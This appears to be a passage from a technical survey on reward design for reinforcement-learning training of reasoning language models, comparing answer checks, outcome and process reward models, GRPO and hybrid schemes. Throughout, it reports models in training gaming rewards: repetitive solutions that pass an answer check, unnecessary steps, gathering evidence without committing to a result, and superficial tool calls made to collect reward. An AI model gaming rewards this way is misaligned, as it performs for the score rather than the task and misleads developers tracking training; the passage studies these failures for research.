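The answer check also had a weakness, since it didn't penalize repetition. In a run that combined it with doubled PRM rewards, some long, highly repetitive solutions began to end in the right answer at step 361, and training collapsed by step 365. The team tried giving such solutions a reward of 0, but the generator produced forms of repetition that their measure missed.

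Liu and colleagues cite other studies in which generators also added correct but unnecessary steps or wrote extremely few steps, without becoming more accurate.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 used rules

DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with programs that checked mathematics and code, plus a rule that rewarded the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that both ORMs and PRMs can be exploited in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes considerable computing power and complicates the process.

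DeepSeek's R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 solutions each. Cheng and colleagues' PRM-only run, which also used 512 solutions per step, failed after 270 steps. The models and learning rates differed, so 270 steps is not a general limit, but a learned reward would have had to withstand far more optimization in R1-Zero's training.

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples 16 solutions to each problem and computes an advantage for each one:

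$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If we count only the answer check and four of the 16 solutions are right, each right solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a solution gets the same number, so the algorithm does not single out the faulty step. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Large gains therefore don't require step-level credit, at least with a strong starting model and many problems that a program can check.

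DeepSeek did use learned rewards for the final R1 model's general tasks. One reward model learned helpfulness from 66,000 preference pairs. Another learned safety from responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response individually labelled safe or unsafe, just as an ORM learns correctness from solutions labelled right or wrong. DeepSeek added preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer use could lead the model to exploit them.

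Rules can also reward the wrong thing. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, warns that format rewards may encourage models to exploit them and that a well-designed prompt can make them unnecessary.

### Combining answer checks with learned scores

Several systems from 2026 keep the answer check as the main reward and limit a learned score's influence, for example by using it only early in training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit videos by calling tools, with a judge model rewarding individual turns. When the judge's weight stayed fixed, its rewards kept rising after update 30 while task success fell. The model kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a result, much like PURE's generators that planned without solving.

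Lowering the judge's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. With this change, the average score on three kinds of task was 0.568, close to the 0.559 from outcome rewards alone. On a fourth kind, the gain over the untrained model was 0.141, compared with 0.050 from outcome rewards alone. Step rewards may help most on tasks where training on outcome rewards alone improves the model little.

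Another approach lets the answer override the process score. In a worked example in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), the correct answer of 117 earns 1.0 and a known near miss of 118 earns 0.6. Any other answer earns a process score, and the system subtracts 0.3 if the solution goes in circles. A generator that almost never succeeds can still learn from these rewards, but someone has to know the answer and anticipate the near misses.

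Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, limit the learned score by comparing it only within a group. Their small scorer reads the generator's hidden states and attention patterns and gives each solution a single score $S_i$. For a group of *G* solutions to one problem, the new advantage is

$$A_i=A_i^{\text{base}}+b\Big(S_i-\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}S_j\Big),$$

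where *b* is 0.1 or 0.3 and a switch can turn the extra term off. Subtracting the group's mean removes the arbitrary constant that pairwise training leaves in the scores. Han and colleagues call the scorer a process reward model, but it learns to rank right solutions above wrong ones from outcome labels, so it is closer to an ORM. They also retrain it periodically on the generator's latest solutions, which gives flaws less time to spread.

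With GRPO, the extra term raised average accuracy from 33.4% to 34.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 45.5% to 45.7% for a 4-billion-parameter one. The chance that at least one of eight samples was right rose by about 3.4 points for both, but half of that increase came from two AIME problems. These gains are small, but they suggest that adding a learned outcome score to an answer check can sometimes help, contrary to what Gao and colleagues found.

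Step credit is more attractive for agents, whose tasks can involve thousands of actions. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a released family of models trained with separate rewards for performance, speed and process. The process reward penalizes mixed languages and badly formed tool calls, and favours well-structured reasoning. Training still credits each action with the rewards that follow it, but the speed reward should discourage padding. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) instead takes step scores from a general-purpose model, without training a reward model, and adds them to the usual outcome-based advantage.

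A developer can also assign credit to individual steps using only the answer check. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes VinePPO, which estimates the value of each partial solution with rollouts from the current generator. The rollouts take a lot of compute, but they avoid the need for a learned scorer that the generator could exploit.

### When there is no reference answer

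If a reference answer exists but correct answers can be worded differently, a language model can judge whether a response matches the reference, which is easier than solving the problem. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes this for free-form answers, and *VTool-R1* (2025) does it for questions about charts and tables. *VTool-R1* also tried rewarding tool use directly, but the models then made superficial tool calls to collect the reward, or avoided tools entirely when mistakes were penalized.

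When a task has no reference answer, the reward has to come from a model's judgment. For DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek used a learned reward model on tasks such as creative writing and trained it on preference data that included the reasoning behind each reward. For R1, it relied on human-annotated examples for tasks without a reliable reward and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. *DeepSeek-R1* calls scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge, and Jia, Fang and colleagues say the same about using PRMs for training.

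An ORM seems suited to this gap because it can score solutions to a new problem without the problem's answer. The DeepMind experiment doesn't test that use, because Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM on labelled solutions to the same problems they then used to train the generator.

PURE's mixed run comes closer, since training used no answers for 7,200 of its 8,000 problems. The answers to the other 800 were enough to prevent the exploitation seen with the PRM alone. However, all 8,000 came from the same collection of competition problems, so the checked problems closely resembled the unchecked ones. A developer training a model to write proofs or legal arguments may have no similar problems with answers that can be checked.

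*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* uses a reward that needs no reference answers. The reward is based on the entropy, or uncertainty, of a second model from a different family, on the theory that a generator can't exploit another family's biases as easily as its own. But the second model can have low uncertainty about a wrong answer, for example when both families have learned the same misconception.

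Exploitation is also harder to notice when references are missing. In both the PURE and video-editing runs, the developers saw the learned reward rise while measured success fell. If they had tracked only the learned reward, both runs would have appeared to be improving.
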